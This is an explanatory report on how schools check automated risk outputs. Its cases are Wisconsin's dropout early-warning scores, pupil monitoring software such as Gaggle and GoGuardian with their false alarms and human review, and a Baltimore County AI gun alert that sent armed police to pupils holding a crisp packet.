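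According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, staff saw each pupil's score, its margin of error and a label of low, moderate or high risk, along with separate ratings for attendance, behaviour, changes of school and test results. A pupil was high-risk if the score plus the margin of error was less than 78.5, and low-risk if the score minus the margin was more than 78.5. With a typical margin of three points, a pupil who scored 75 was high-risk and one who scored 76 was moderate-risk. A counsellor who saw only the labels would think the two pupils differed much more than they did.

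The department compared the score to a car's "check engine" light, which means that somebody should take a closer look (Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction). Staff could check the attendance and suspension figures, which were in their own records. But they could not check how the system combined more than 40 pieces of information, or whether the score meant what the department said it meant.

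Wisconsin's education department explained a score of 60 as meaning that 60% of similar pupils had graduated on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders with their outcomes and found that the scores were consistently too pessimistic. White pupils with a real graduation rate of 80% had scores of around 35, and non-White pupils with the same rate had scores closer to 60. The system still ranked pupils usefully. Nearly 97% of pupils it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and just under 70% of the high-risk group.

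About seven in ten high-risk labels went to pupils who graduated on time, though some may have done so because their schools helped them. In a typical year, 11% of pupils were labelled high-risk and 6% moderate-risk. Out of 1,000 pupils, about 33 high-risk pupils did not graduate on time, along with ten moderate-risk and 25 low-risk pupils. More than a third of the pupils who did not graduate on time were therefore in the low-risk group, which staff had the least reason to look at.

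#### Unequal false alarms

In April 2023, the news site The Markup reported on the department's internal analysis of how the system treated different groups. The false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils and 18 points higher for Hispanic pupils than for White pupils. The system used race as an input, which PBS Wisconsin described as controversial.

This seems to contradict Perdomo and colleagues, who found that the scores exaggerated the risk more for White pupils. Both findings can be true if the false alarm rate means the share of on-time graduates who had been flagged. For example, suppose there are two groups of 1,000 pupils, and in each group 60% of flagged pupils and 95% of the others graduate on time. If the system flags 400 pupils in the first group and 50 in the second, a flag is equally reliable in both, but about 30% of the graduates in the first group had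 been flagged, compared with 3% in the second.

The two findings describe different harms. A Black pupil who was going to graduate was more likely to be given a label that could lower her teachers' expectations. But if a school helped pupils in order of their scores, a non-White pupil who was at risk would wait behind White pupils whose risk was no greater. A counsellor looking at one pupil at a time would be unlikely to notice either problem.

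#### Whether the labels helped

Perdomo and colleagues also tested whether a high-risk label made a pupil more likely to graduate, which it should do if schools respond to it well. They compared pupils just on either side of the line between moderate and high risk, who should have been almost identical except for the label. If *Y* is 1 for a pupil who graduates on time and 0 otherwise, they were estimating:

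effect = average of [*Y*(high label) − *Y*(moderate label)] at the line

The estimated increase was 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6), so the label may have helped a lot, done nothing or done a little harm. For a change from low to moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Perdomo and colleagues kept their cautious conclusion when they published the paper in 2025.

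These numbers apply only to pupils near the cutoffs, and the method can't show how the label affected a pupil with a score of 30. It also can't separate the quality of the forecasts from the quality of the schools' responses. The state did not systematically collect data on what schools did with the scores, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Some counsellors may have ignored a label, and others may have agreed with it but had no tutor or mentor to offer.

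Perdomo and colleagues found that once they knew a pupil's school and district, facts about the pupil only slightly improved their ability to identify future dropouts. Five schools accounted for 10% of all dropouts in Wisconsin. A score could therefore be accurate across the state and still be of little use to a counsellor choosing between two pupils at her own school. Perdomo and colleagues argue that the state could direct help just as well by choosing schools rather than individual pupils, and that this would be cheaper and easier to explain.

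The department withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. It told districts that it was pausing the system to explore tools that would meet schools' current needs (Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction), and in August 2026 its website still had a notice that it was evaluating the system's future. A record 92% of pupils graduated on time in 2024–25, according to Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*. This is very weak evidence that withdrawing the scores did no harm, because many other things affect graduation.

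### When a teacher knows better, and when she only thinks so

Suppose the girl with the chemistry forecast lost her father in September. The program's forecast of a C is based mostly on two tests she took in October, though she got mostly As and Bs the previous year. The head of sixth form knows about the death and raises the forecast to a B.

This is a good override. The program had no data on the bereavement, which is a specific reason to think the October tests are a poor guide to next summer's exam. The earlier results are separate evidence of what the girl can do. The head should still ask the chemistry teacher how she has worked since, because grief may affect the exam too. If the girl gets a C, that won't show the head was wrong to change the forecast.

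The psychologist Paul Meehl described this kind of exception in 1954. A formula might predict very well whether a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore its prediction. Meehl and two colleagues later warned that experts who are free to make exceptions tend to make too many. A teacher who lowers a boy's forecast because he is often absent is making this mistake if the program already uses attendance, because she is counting his absences twice.

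The same freedom can let in bias. The head looks at two boys with forecasts of C and almost identical test scores. She knows the first boy's parents well, and they have told her that he is having a difficult term, so she gives him a B. The second boy's parents have never contacted the school, so she doesn't know that he has been looking after his younger sisters since his mother went into hospital, and she leaves his grade at C.

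A teacher checking predicted grades may judge everything she knows fairly, but she knows more about some families than others. Suppose ten pupils from families she knows well and ten from families she doesn't have all had a serious setback. She might hear about eight of the setbacks in the first group and three in the second, which would leave two pupils in the first group and seven in the second with forecasts that are too low. If she also finds excuses more believable when they come from confident, well-spoken parents, the gap will be wider.

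Banning overrides would protect the second boy from unequal treatment but leave the bereaved girl with a C. A better rule would require the head to write down what happened, why the program's data missed it and what other evidence supports the new grade. She should also ask every pupil whose results have dropped whether something has happened, instead of waiting for parents to tell her.

### What a reviewer can usefully check

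The inputs are the easiest part to check, because they are facts about the past. The head can check that the test scores belong to the right pupil and that a missed test was not entered as a zero. She should also check when the tests were taken. After the pandemic cancelled Wisconsin's 2020 tests, the state calculated the next year's risk scores for eighth-graders from tests they had taken in sixth grade. A counsellor who knew this could look for more recent evidence. Missing risk scores also need attention, because the department warned that a blank did not mean a pupil was safe.

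Missing context is harder to check for, because the reviewer has to know roughly what the program already takes into account. Useful facts are recent, specific and absent from the data, such as a bereavement, a new diagnosis or a change of teacher. A general feeling that a pupil is bright or lazy is much weaker evidence, and the pupil's past marks probably reflect it already. *DEWS and the Proposed EWIMS Dashboard* (2016) describes a proposal to let Wisconsin schools use their own criteria to add or remove names on the list of pupils at risk. This would have let staff use what they knew about pupils, but with the same risk of bias.

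Reviewers often don't check whether the pupil resembles those whose data was used to build the model. Wisconsin's model for eighth-graders in 2020–21 used data from pupils who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, before the pandemic. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) points out that small districts may have too few past pupils to build a model and have to use data from elsewhere. A teacher can't inspect the model, but she can ask the supplier which schools and years the data came from.

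If the data included hardly anyone like this pupil, perhaps because she arrived from another country last spring, the forecast deserves little weight. The teacher's forecast may not be much better, since the teacher has hardly taught anyone like her either. For internal decisions, the teacher could write "B or C" and revise the forecast after the next test.

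## Checking safeguarding flags from pupil monitoring software

A safeguarding lead who reads that a boy wants to die has to decide what to do that day, whereas a teacher who is unsure about a grade forecast can write "B or C" and wait for the next test. Some companies employ people to screen alerts before schools see them. This removes many false alarms, but a screener who doesn't know the pupil may dismiss a real concern without the school hearing about it.

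### From the keyboard to the school

Suppose the boy in the invented school types his sentence on a school laptop at nine in the evening. The software first has to classify it. Beacon, which GoGuardian sells to American schools, uses models trained on examples labelled by people with experience of mental health risks. It sorts alerts about suicide and self-harm into five categories. The most urgent, "Active Planning", covers behaviour such as writing a suicide note, while "Suicide Research" covers the kind of reading a pupil might do for an assignment.

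A company reviewer may then read the alert, depending on the product and what the school has paid for. IndyStar's *Schools can monitor students to the keystroke. Is it worth it?* reports that some alerts go straight to schools, while others go to a review team that decides whether the school needs to know.

The school's own reviewer, often a counsellor in the United States and the safeguarding lead in England, usually sees more than the flagged sentence. A Beacon alert includes the pupil's name, any available screenshots and the pages the pupil visited in the 15 minutes before and after. That would probably be enough to tell whether the boy was writing about *Romeo and Juliet*. But the notification email leaves out the content that triggered the alert, so a reviewer who reads only the email can't assess it.

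Parents or the police may hear about a flag next. Gaggle, another American company, emails the school about non-urgent concerns and phones about urgent ones. If nobody answers after three attempts and a child's life seems to be in imminent danger, it asks the police to check on the child, according to Gaggle's *Student Trust and Privacy Center*. The company says this happens with about 0.41% of the incidents it reports.

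Gaggle also offers a service called AfterHours, in which its own crisis counsellors contact parents at night if a pupil seems to be in immediate danger, and school staff are told the next school day. This may well be the right decision, because a pupil in danger at midnight can't wait for the school to open, but it means nobody who knows the pupil has checked the alert before the parents are called. *Unlocking Student Safety* (McIntosh-Goldman, 2025) gives "My mother hit me again" as an example of a message that Gaggle's reviewers would treat as urgent. A school counsellor would know not to call that mother first, but a company counsellor would have to work this out from the message.

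### The companies' reviewers

O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, examined the websites of 14 companies that sell monitoring to American schools. All 14 used automated flagging, and 12 monitored pupils 24 hours a day, wherever they were. Only six reported that people reviewed the alerts.

The count of six companies with human review teams is probably too low. O'Daffer and colleagues, who collected their data between February and June 2024, listed Gaggle as having no such team, but Hetherington's *The Gaggle Safety Team* (2022) had already described hundreds of reviewers there. The mistake is understandable because company websites are marketing and can be unclear. For example, one answer on Gaggle's privacy page says the company does not monitor web browsers, while another says it monitors activity on Safari, Edge and Chrome.

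Gaggle now promises that a human team based in the United States will review every alert, at all hours. One reviewer reads the flagged item and the text around it and passes anything worrying to a second, who decides how urgent it is. The company says its reviewers get rigorous training, including on implicit bias, and that their supervisors have an average of five years' experience with Gaggle.

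Former Gaggle reviewers, however, told The 74, an education news site, that they had little training and were under pressure to put speed before quality. Hundreds of them earned $10 an hour on monthly contracts. Job descriptions seen by BuzzFeed News did not require first-level reviewers to have experience of counselling or working with children. Gaggle used as many as 600 contractors at a time and only about two dozen employees, according to LA School Report. These accounts are several years old, and the company may have improved its training since.

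In the 2020–21 school year, Gaggle's software picked out more than 41 million items for people to review. If 600 contractors had shared them equally, each would have read about 68,000, or 187 a day without a day off. At a minute per item, that is about three hours of reading a day. This is manageable, but a minute isn't long to make sense of a teenager's private conversation.

Gaggle also hides pupils' identities from its reviewers. This may protect pupils from prejudice, but it deprives reviewers of the kind of independent evidence that helped the child-welfare screeners in Pennsylvania resist wrong scores. A reviewer who doesn't know that the boy harmed himself last year may read his sentence as a joke. If he wrote it in Polish, the reviewer would also be relying on a translation service.

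GoGuardian's reviewers read only Active Planning alerts, and only for schools that buy the Beacon 24/7 plan. The company says they take under three and a half minutes on average to receive an alert, review it and start contacting the school. If a reviewer decides the alert belongs in a less serious category, nobody phones the school.

Sources differ on two of GoGuardian's competitors, Securly and Lightspeed. O'Daffer and colleagues found a human review team at Lightspeed but not at Securly, whereas a comparison table on GoGuardian's website lists human review and phone calls for both. The sources could both be right about Securly if it introduced human review after the survey. In the UK, Senso's *Safeguarding, Classroom Management and IT Tools for Schools* advertises human moderation and "human-reviewed triage" for safeguarding leads. A school that buys such a service should ask which alerts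 people read and at what hours, because "human review" covers every alert at Gaggle but only the most urgent category at GoGuardian.

### Why most flags can be false

The share of flags that are true depends on the base rate, which here is the proportion of pupils who are at serious risk. Call the base rate *b*, the share of those pupils whom the software flags *c*, and the share of all other pupils whom it flags *f*. True flags make up *bc* of all pupils and false flags make up (1 − *b*)*f*, so:

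share of flags that are true = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

A hypothetical district has 10,000 pupils, 20 of them at serious risk. The software flags 90% of those 20, which gives 18 true flags. It also flags 2% of the other 9,980, which gives about 200 false ones. So only about one in twelve of the 218 flags is true, although the software classifies about 98% of pupils correctly.

| Invented case | True flags | False flags | Share true |
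|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 18 | 200 | 8% |
| Software catches all 20 pupils at risk | 20 | 200 | 9% |
| Software flags 1% of other pupils, not 2% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 100 pupils are at risk, not 20 | 90 | 198 | 31% |

Catching every pupil at risk would matter enormously to the two the software missed, but it would barely change the flags the lead sees. For half the flags in this district to be true, the software could flag at most about 0.18% of the pupils who are not at risk.

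A company's figure for how many at-risk pupils its software catches is therefore little help in predicting how many false alarms a school will get. NBCC (2025), which certifies American counsellors, cites research in which AI tools were 72% to 93% effective at identifying suicide risk from social media and health records. Even if the 93% figure applied to software on school laptops, a school would still need to know *f* to estimate its number of false alarms.

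The base rate also depends on what a school counts as a real concern. If it counts bullying and low mood as well as immediate danger, more of its flags will be true. *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* reports that nearly 2,200 pupils in Vancouver, Washington, about 10% of the district, were the subject of a Gaggle alert in one year. If one pupil in 500 there was at serious risk, as in the invented district, at most one in 50 of the flagged pupils was at serious risk.

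If a company reviewer checks the flags first and forwards 95% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones, the school gets about 17 true flags and 20 false ones. Nearly half are then true, and the lead has 37 to deal with instead of 218. On average, the reviewer dismisses about one real concern, and the lead can't reconsider that decision because the flag never reaches the school. After 30 days, Gaggle deletes data that it judged harmless, so a school that later learned of a pupil's crisis might find nothing left to check.

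McIntosh-Goldman reports that Gaggle's reviewers sent schools less than 3% of what its AI flagged in the 2024–25 school year, and concludes that AI-only monitoring would send schools 40 times as many alerts. That is a fair estimate for Gaggle's AI without its reviewers, but it may not hold for a rival's product, since a company that employs no reviewers has good reason to make its software flag less.

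### What false flags do to the reviewer

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly, or with less care, after many false alarms. If 8% of flags are true and they arrive in random order, there is a 19% chance that the first 20 are all false, so a new safeguarding lead could spend weeks following up alerts without finding a child in danger.

A lead can reasonably expect the next flag to be false, because it usually will be. A lead who dismissed all 218 flags in the invented district without opening them would be right about 92% of them, but would miss all 18 pupils the software had found. Fatigue sets in gradually, and the lead may begin to read only the first line of an alert and skip the browsing history. In laboratory searches, people also tend to miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare.

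Repeated false flags about one pupil may be worse. A girl who writes horror stories could set off an alert every fortnight, and the fifth might come from something she wrote about herself. GoGuardian shows staff what they did about a pupil's earlier alerts, which could help them notice if she is getting worse. But seeing four harmless alerts could also make them more likely to dismiss the fifth.

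The head of security for Minneapolis schools, Jason Matlock, got nearly 1,300 emails from Gaggle in six months, or about seven a day. According to Giving Compass, the first three arrived within a few minutes of each other, all about children watching cartoon porn. Matlock found the number overwhelming at first, but felt he had been able to save pupils from suicide. His account shows that a reviewer can find real cases among hundreds of trivial ones, though it doesn't show how many he missed.

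Company screening would have spared Matlock some of this, but only by having other people read the false alarms. Gaggle's reviewers also saw explicit material, which some former reviewers said had traumatised them.

### Lawrence, Kansas

The most detailed public records come from Lawrence, Kansas, where schools began using Gaggle in November 2023. Over the next ten months, Gaggle reported more than 1,200 incidents to the district. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, including more than 200 false alarms about homework, according to an Associated Press analysis described in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025).

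Gaggle advertises "less than 1% false positives" on its product page, which is hard to reconcile with the two-thirds figure, but the two may measure different things. If Gaggle means that it wrongly flags less than 1% of harmless items, the claim could be true and still be almost useless to a school, because 1% of the nine billion items it scanned in 2025–26 is 90 million. If it means that less than 1% of its alerts are false, the Lawrence officials clearly disagreed, though they may have had a stricter idea of what counts as an issue. For example, a pupil's violent short story might fit one of Gaggle's categories and still need no action.

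Gaggle's reviewers had presumably approved the alerts that turned out to be non-issues in Lawrence, since the company says that people check every alert. One pupil had written "I wanted to kill" about a fly in an email to her grandmother. Another wrote that they were "gonna die" after running a fitness test in Crocs. School staff questioned both pupils, according to The Washington Post's *AI safety tool sparks student backlash after flagging art as porn* (2025). Anyone who read the whole message about the fly should have been able to dismiss it, so the reviewer either didn't read all of it or thought it safer to let the school decide.

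The image flags were harder for the school to check. Gaggle's software removed photographs from pupils' accounts because it had classified them as nudity or child pornography. Security guards took Opal Morris out of class for questioning, and she later worked out that the flagged photograph showed two girls in tank tops. When an image appears to be sexually explicit material involving a child, Gaggle tells the school that it exists but does not send it. There are good legal reasons for this, but it means the school's reviewer has to assess the flag without seeing the image. Lawrence administrators made one pupil describe every picture in her art portfolio, according to the lawsuit reported in Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court* (2025).

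The district seems to have had wide discretion over what to do with most flags, and it reported only 18 incidents, or about 1.5%, to the police. But a "non-issue" in the records could still mean that an adult had called a child out of class.

Nine current and former pupils sued the district in August 2025, alleging unconstitutional searches. A federal judge dismissed the claims against individual school officials because of qualified immunity, which protects officials from being sued unless they broke clearly established law. She found that the pupils couldn't show the questioning was clearly unlawful, according to Bloomberg Law. In July 2026 she ordered the district to pay the pupils about $113,000 in legal fees and costs for breaking the state's open-records law in its handling of requests about Gaggle and the software that replaced it, the Lawrence Journal-World reported.

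That software is ManagedMethods, which the district adopted without a school board vote. O'Daffer and colleagues list it among the products with no human review team. If that is still correct, Lawrence's staff are now the first people to see each alert. They may get more false flags, but outside reviewers no longer decide which alerts they see.

### Polk County and Tennessee

In Polk County, Florida, a district of more than 100,000 pupils, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. According to Lurye, these led to 72 involuntary hospitalisation cases under the Baker Act, a state law that lets the authorities require a mental health examination for people who pose a risk to themselves or others. That is about one case for every seven alerts.

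The figures don't show how many of the 72 cases protected a child and how many harmed one. Nobody has published how many of the pupils turned out to be in danger, or whether a conversation with a counsellor would have been enough. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, says many children remember these examinations as traumatic. As Lurye describes it, the Baker Act permits an examination but doesn't require one after every alert, so officials had to judge each pupil's case separately. The officers who gave these figures to the school board worked for the safety programme, which may have shaped how the district responded.

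Polk County got far fewer alerts than Lawrence, a much smaller district. Polk may have set its software to report only the worst cases, or the safety programme may have received only some of the alerts. Either would help explain why such a large share of Polk's alerts led to an examination, and would make the two districts' figures a poor guide to which one checked its flags better.

Tennessee law left less room for discretion. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl at Fairview Middle School was chatting online with friends who had teased her about her tanned skin and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied that they would kill all the Mexicans. Gaggle's software flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her parents couldn't speak to her until the next day.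 Lurye reports that a court later confined her to her home for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required her to have a psychological evaluation.

Her mother blames technology that picks out words and ignores the context. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, blames the school system for not using the product as intended, and says he wishes it had been "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment". If Gaggle followed its own procedure, two of its reviewers had read the message in context before the school heard about it. Blaming only the software therefore ignores the responsibility of the people who handled the alert, including whoever at the school read the conversation and called the police.

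A Tennessee law passed that year requires schools to report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police immediately. Staff could still decide whether an ugly joke that didn't mention a school was such a threat. But an official who has minutes to decide, and who will be blamed if the joke turns out to be serious, has a strong incentive to call it a threat. The law did not require an arrest or a strip-search, which were decisions for the police.

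Other pupils have got into trouble over words they never sent. IndyStar describes an Arizona pupil who typed a joke about a school shooting in an email to his teacher and then deleted it. His school suspended him for 45 days, then shortened the suspension to 11. Somebody checking the alert could have taken the deletion as a sign that he had reconsidered the joke.

### The case for monitoring

Monitoring tools sometimes find pupils whom adults would otherwise have missed, because a teacher at the front of the room cannot see what each pupil is typing. *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology* (Klein, March 2026) describes a pupil who asked a chatbot to help write an email telling their mother about suicidal thoughts. Another ran several searches about anatomy that could have been biology homework, then asked an AI tool how to commit suicide. Securly identified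 both pupils and told their districts.

Speed is another advantage. Patterson told IndyStar that the median time between a pupil typing a suicide note and a call to the school is about seven minutes. Officials in Lawrence say Gaggle detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and one school board member there defended accepting the false alarms "for the greater good".

The companies' larger claims are much less convincing. Gaggle says its alerts helped to save the lives of 1,408 pupils who were attempting or planning suicide in 2020–21. About 3,000 Americans aged 10 to 19 die by suicide each year, and Gaggle covers about a tenth of the country's pupils, so we would expect around 300 deaths a year among them without monitoring. Gaggle can't have prevented 1,408 deaths unless its pupils were at several times the usual risk. The figure is more believable as a count of pupils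 in crisis whom an alert helped adults to reach, which would still be a substantial benefit.

Independent research doesn't settle how large that benefit is. O'Daffer and colleagues found very little on whether these products improve pupils' lives or prevent harm. Jackson (2026) reports in *Your Kids Are Being Watched* that RAND, a research organisation, found scant evidence in 2023 that they prevent suicide. Lightspeed told IndyStar that it was considering paying for outside research, but that outcomes are hard to prove when the success stories are so sensitive. Sensitivity does make individual stories hard to use as proof, but it wouldn't stop a company from comparing hospital admissions for self-harm across schools that started using the software at different, randomly chosen times.

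Whether 18 true flags justify 200 false ones depends largely on what happens after each false flag. Chele Pierce, a high school counsellor in Vancouver, says that an alert gives her a chance to meet a pupil she may not know and build a relationship. If each false flag leads to ten minutes with somebody like her, the burden seems small for reaching 18 children in danger, but it is much harder to defend if each one brings security guards to the classroom door.

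A well-meant response to a flag can still harm a pupil. The news site The 74 reports that Gaggle used to flag words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and that on at least one occasion school officials in Minneapolis outed a pupil to their parents. Even when a reviewer correctly decides that a pupil is in no danger, ringing home to explain the alert can put the pupil at risk.

### Pupils the software never flags

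GoGuardian's template letter for school staff says that neither the school nor Beacon can detect every suicidal pupil. The invented district's software missed two of 20 pupils, but a real district couldn't calculate that number because it wouldn't know about all 20.

Monitoring software misses some messages because of how pupils write them. In March 2026, Lightspeed Systems (2026) added emoji detection to its monitoring product and said that phrases combining words with emojis had "historically been invisible" to text-based monitoring. Before then, a pupil who replaced a word with a gun emoji could have escaped notice, however carefully staff read their alerts. Gaggle adds filters for local slang when districts report it, so somebody has to notice the slang first.

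Klein reports that Securly flagged 2% of pupils' exchanges with AI tools as potentially unsafe between December 2025 and February 2026, compared with 0.4% of their internet searches. Pupils may be telling chatbots things they wouldn't type into a search engine. But Securly has had years to refine its system for searches and has only just started on chatbots, so many of the extra flags may be false. The company's chief executive says it is too early to explain the difference.

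An alert can also go unnoticed. GoGuardian requires schools to receive notifications for Active Planning alerts, but notifications for the other four categories are optional. If the software put the boy's sentence under "Suicide Ideation" (thoughts about suicide) and his school had switched those notifications off, the alert would stay on a web page until someone happened to look.

Monitoring may stop a pupil from reaching help. The Lawrence lawsuit alleges that Gaggle often intercepted messages about mental health before teachers, counsellors or parents could read them. Gaggle does seem to have blocked at least some harmless emails. When Suzana Kennedy, one of the pupils who sued, asked the district for its Gaggle records, administrators told her that Gaggle was blocking their replies.

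Pupils who know they are being monitored can also switch to their own phones, which most of these products don't cover. O'Daffer and colleagues point out that pupils who have only a school device, such as those from poorer families, are probably under heavier surveillance. These pupils are therefore more likely to be questioned about a harmless joke, while the software may miss a richer classmate who writes about real danger on a personal phone.

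When monitoring software misses a pupil who is struggling, the warning has to come from a person. An opinion piece in Education Week in September 2026 argues that teachers often see the first signs, such as a talkative pupil who has gone quiet or one who stopped smiling three weeks ago. A teacher who notices such a change has to tell the safeguarding lead, even if the software has shown nothing unusual all term.

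## A cancelled gun alert that still brought armed police

On the evening of 20 October 2025, three officials in Baltimore County, Maryland, reviewed an alert about a possible gun at Kenwood High School and correctly cancelled it. The object was a bag of crisps. Seventeen minutes after the cancellation, police began arriving at the school, where they drew their guns and handcuffed pupils who were waiting for a ride home from football practice. The officials' check didn't prevent this because the principal had received the same alert and reported it to the school's police officer. The principal told investigators that she hadn't noticed the cancellation.

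### From the camera to the handcuffs

Baltimore County's schools use Omnilert, a program that scans security camera images for objects that look like guns. The school board approved the $2.66 million contract in August 2023, according to Conduit Street's *Safer Schools* (2023), and the district had the system running in every school by spring 2024. Omnilert's monitoring team reviewed the Kenwood image before forwarding it to the district, where safety staff check the alerts they receive. The staff call the police when they validate an alert, and nothing more should happen once they cancel one.

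Most of the times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The entries marked with an asterisk come from the pupils' later lawsuit, as described in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* (2026).

| Time (pm) | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6:30* | Taki Allen, aged 16, is waiting outside with three friends and a bag of Doritos from his coach |
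| Shortly before 7:04* | The software flags the bag, and Omnilert's reviewers approve the alert |
| 7:04 | The alert goes out to the district for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | The district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a police officer who works with schools cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
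| 7:21* | The police send officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Accounts of the next few minutes differ. The lawsuit alleges that officers from at least six cars ordered all four teenagers to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* reports that police detained all four but searched only one. It also suggests that the alert was cancelled after the search, which contradicts the district's timeline.

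### Two reviews of the same image

Omnilert's reviewers and the district's officials judged the same event differently. Company spokesman Blake Mitchell said the monitoring team had verified the image and forwarded it within seconds because it closely resembled someone holding a gun, according to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. He thought it would look like a gun to most people even if they knew it wasn't one. Police showed the image to Allen, who said it looked like a bag of chips, and the three officials apparently agreed.

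The disagreement doesn't prove that Omnilert's reviewers were careless. The company says it forwards anything that could be a firearm because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. If a stricter reviewer makes the final decision, the first reviewer can reasonably forward a doubtful image.

But according to the lawsuit, the district had set up the system to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert approved an alert. They therefore heard about the possible gun after only the more lenient of the two checks. District officials reviewed the alert properly only after it had gone out, and then had to cancel it for everyone who had received it.

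The lawsuit also alleges that the alert carried a 90% confidence rating. A principal could easily read this as a nine-in-ten chance that a pupil had a gun. But such ratings usually reflect how well an image matches what the software has learned to recognise, and they can be badly wrong as estimates of real danger. Maryland's Inspector General for Education later found that fewer than 1% of the district's alerts had required a call to the police.

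### Whether the principal missed the cancellation or overrode it

The district first said that the principal didn't know about the cancellation and had followed protocol by contacting the school's police officer. Its spokeswoman corrected this three days after the incident, saying that administrators are expected to work directly with the central security office. In its statement on 28 October, the district added that principals and other staff receive the alerts only "for awareness purposes". The district misstated its own protocol even though it had time to look it up, so it isn't surprising that a principal made a mistake when she thought a pupil might have a gun.

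The principal gave the inspector general's investigators a fuller account, which The Baltimore Banner reported. She opened the alert in a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. She said she noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and hearing from the police that they had cleared the grounds. The investigators thought that someone using a phone to zoom in on a pupil's hand could miss the cancellation notice.

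The pupils' lawyer, Lon Engel, gives a different account, saying the principal had photos and video and "still overrides the cancellation". WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips* quotes him and attributes the same claim to the lawsuit. In International Business Times UK's more detailed and more cautious account of the lawsuit, the principal allegedly opened the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation and sent the school's police officer a screenshot, without acknowledging the cancellation notice.

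She could not have overridden the decision to cancel the alert without knowing about it, and none of these accounts cites a message or witness showing that she knew before the police set out. But if she first opened the alert at about 7:16, the cancellation should have been on her phone for ten minutes, which doesn't help her case. She could still have missed it by tapping on the earlier message, and I would not expect a busy person to read every text in order.

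An honest mistake seems more likely than a deliberate override, but the evidence for it is mostly her own account, and no court has examined it.

In text messages quoted in the lawsuit, the school's police officer told the principal after the search that it had been a bag of chips, adding a laughing emoji, and she replied "Bwahahaha, thanks for checking". The pupils cite these messages as evidence that the adults made light of what had happened. Her reply may also mean that she thought she was asking the officer to check the image and didn't expect him to set off an armed response.

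Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*, a blog post on risk management, reports that her original text described the object as "maybe not" a gun. If so, her doubt was lost before it reached the first officer, who was responding to a report of a person with a weapon. The lawsuit alleges that the responding officers had the picture but didn't look at it properly before drawing their guns.

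### What the inspector general found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several people complained about the system. In November 2025, it reported that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand and to an unidentified object sticking out slightly beyond his fingers. Omnilert had earlier blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way he held it.

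The investigators found no bias in the software because it detects objects and does not consider race or gender. However, software that ignores race can still make more mistakes about one group, for instance if it recognises objects less accurately against darker skin. Comparing false alarm rates between groups would be better evidence, but neither The Baltimore Banner nor WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* mentions such a comparison.

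The finding also doesn't cover the people who handled the alert. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, asked whether the principal would have reported it if the pupils had been white. The Public Justice Center (2025), a Maryland advocacy group, sees the response as part of a pattern in a district where Black pupils are 39% of enrolment but receive 62% of suspensions. Those figures make the question reasonable, but they can't show why the principal acted as she did.

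It is unclear how much training the principal had. The district told investigators that it trained principals in person before switching the system on, but it had no attendance logs to prove this. The investigators found that there had been only a few meetings about the alerts and no individual training. According to Bureau of AI, the principal apparently had no training on the tool.

The principal probably also had little practice with these alerts. Engel says the county gets 12 false positives a day. It has roughly 175 schools, so if the alerts were spread evenly, each principal would see one about every two weeks. The central safety staff would see all 12 each day and would know from experience that nearly all end in cancellation.

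News reports disagree about what the 99% figure means. The Baltimore Banner reports that the inspector general found fewer than 1% of alerts required a call to the police. The lawsuit treats the other 99% as false positives, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. But a toy gun or a security officer's holstered pistol might correctly set off an alert without anyone needing to call the police. Still, most of the alerts were probably false, for the same base-rate reasons as with monitoring software.

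The inspector general made three main recommendations:

- The district should review how many people receive alerts.
- Staff should view alerts in the Omnilert app instead of relying on text messages, so that everyone sees them in the same format.
- Senior school staff and the police should have training twice a year on what to do with an alert.

The first recommendation is probably the most useful. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, ten of them in the police department. If every alert went to that many people, 12 alerts a day across the county would produce 180 notifications. Suppose a recipient misses the cancellation and calls for help once in every 100,000 notifications. Police would then go to a school by mistake about once every year and a half, or about once every four and a half years with five recipients per alert. The error rate is invented, but the calculation shows why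 even very careful staff will eventually repeat the Kenwood mistake if enough of them receive every alert.

The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November. Training should help, but it relies on people remembering a rule in an emergency that most of them will never have faced.

### The lawsuit and the replies

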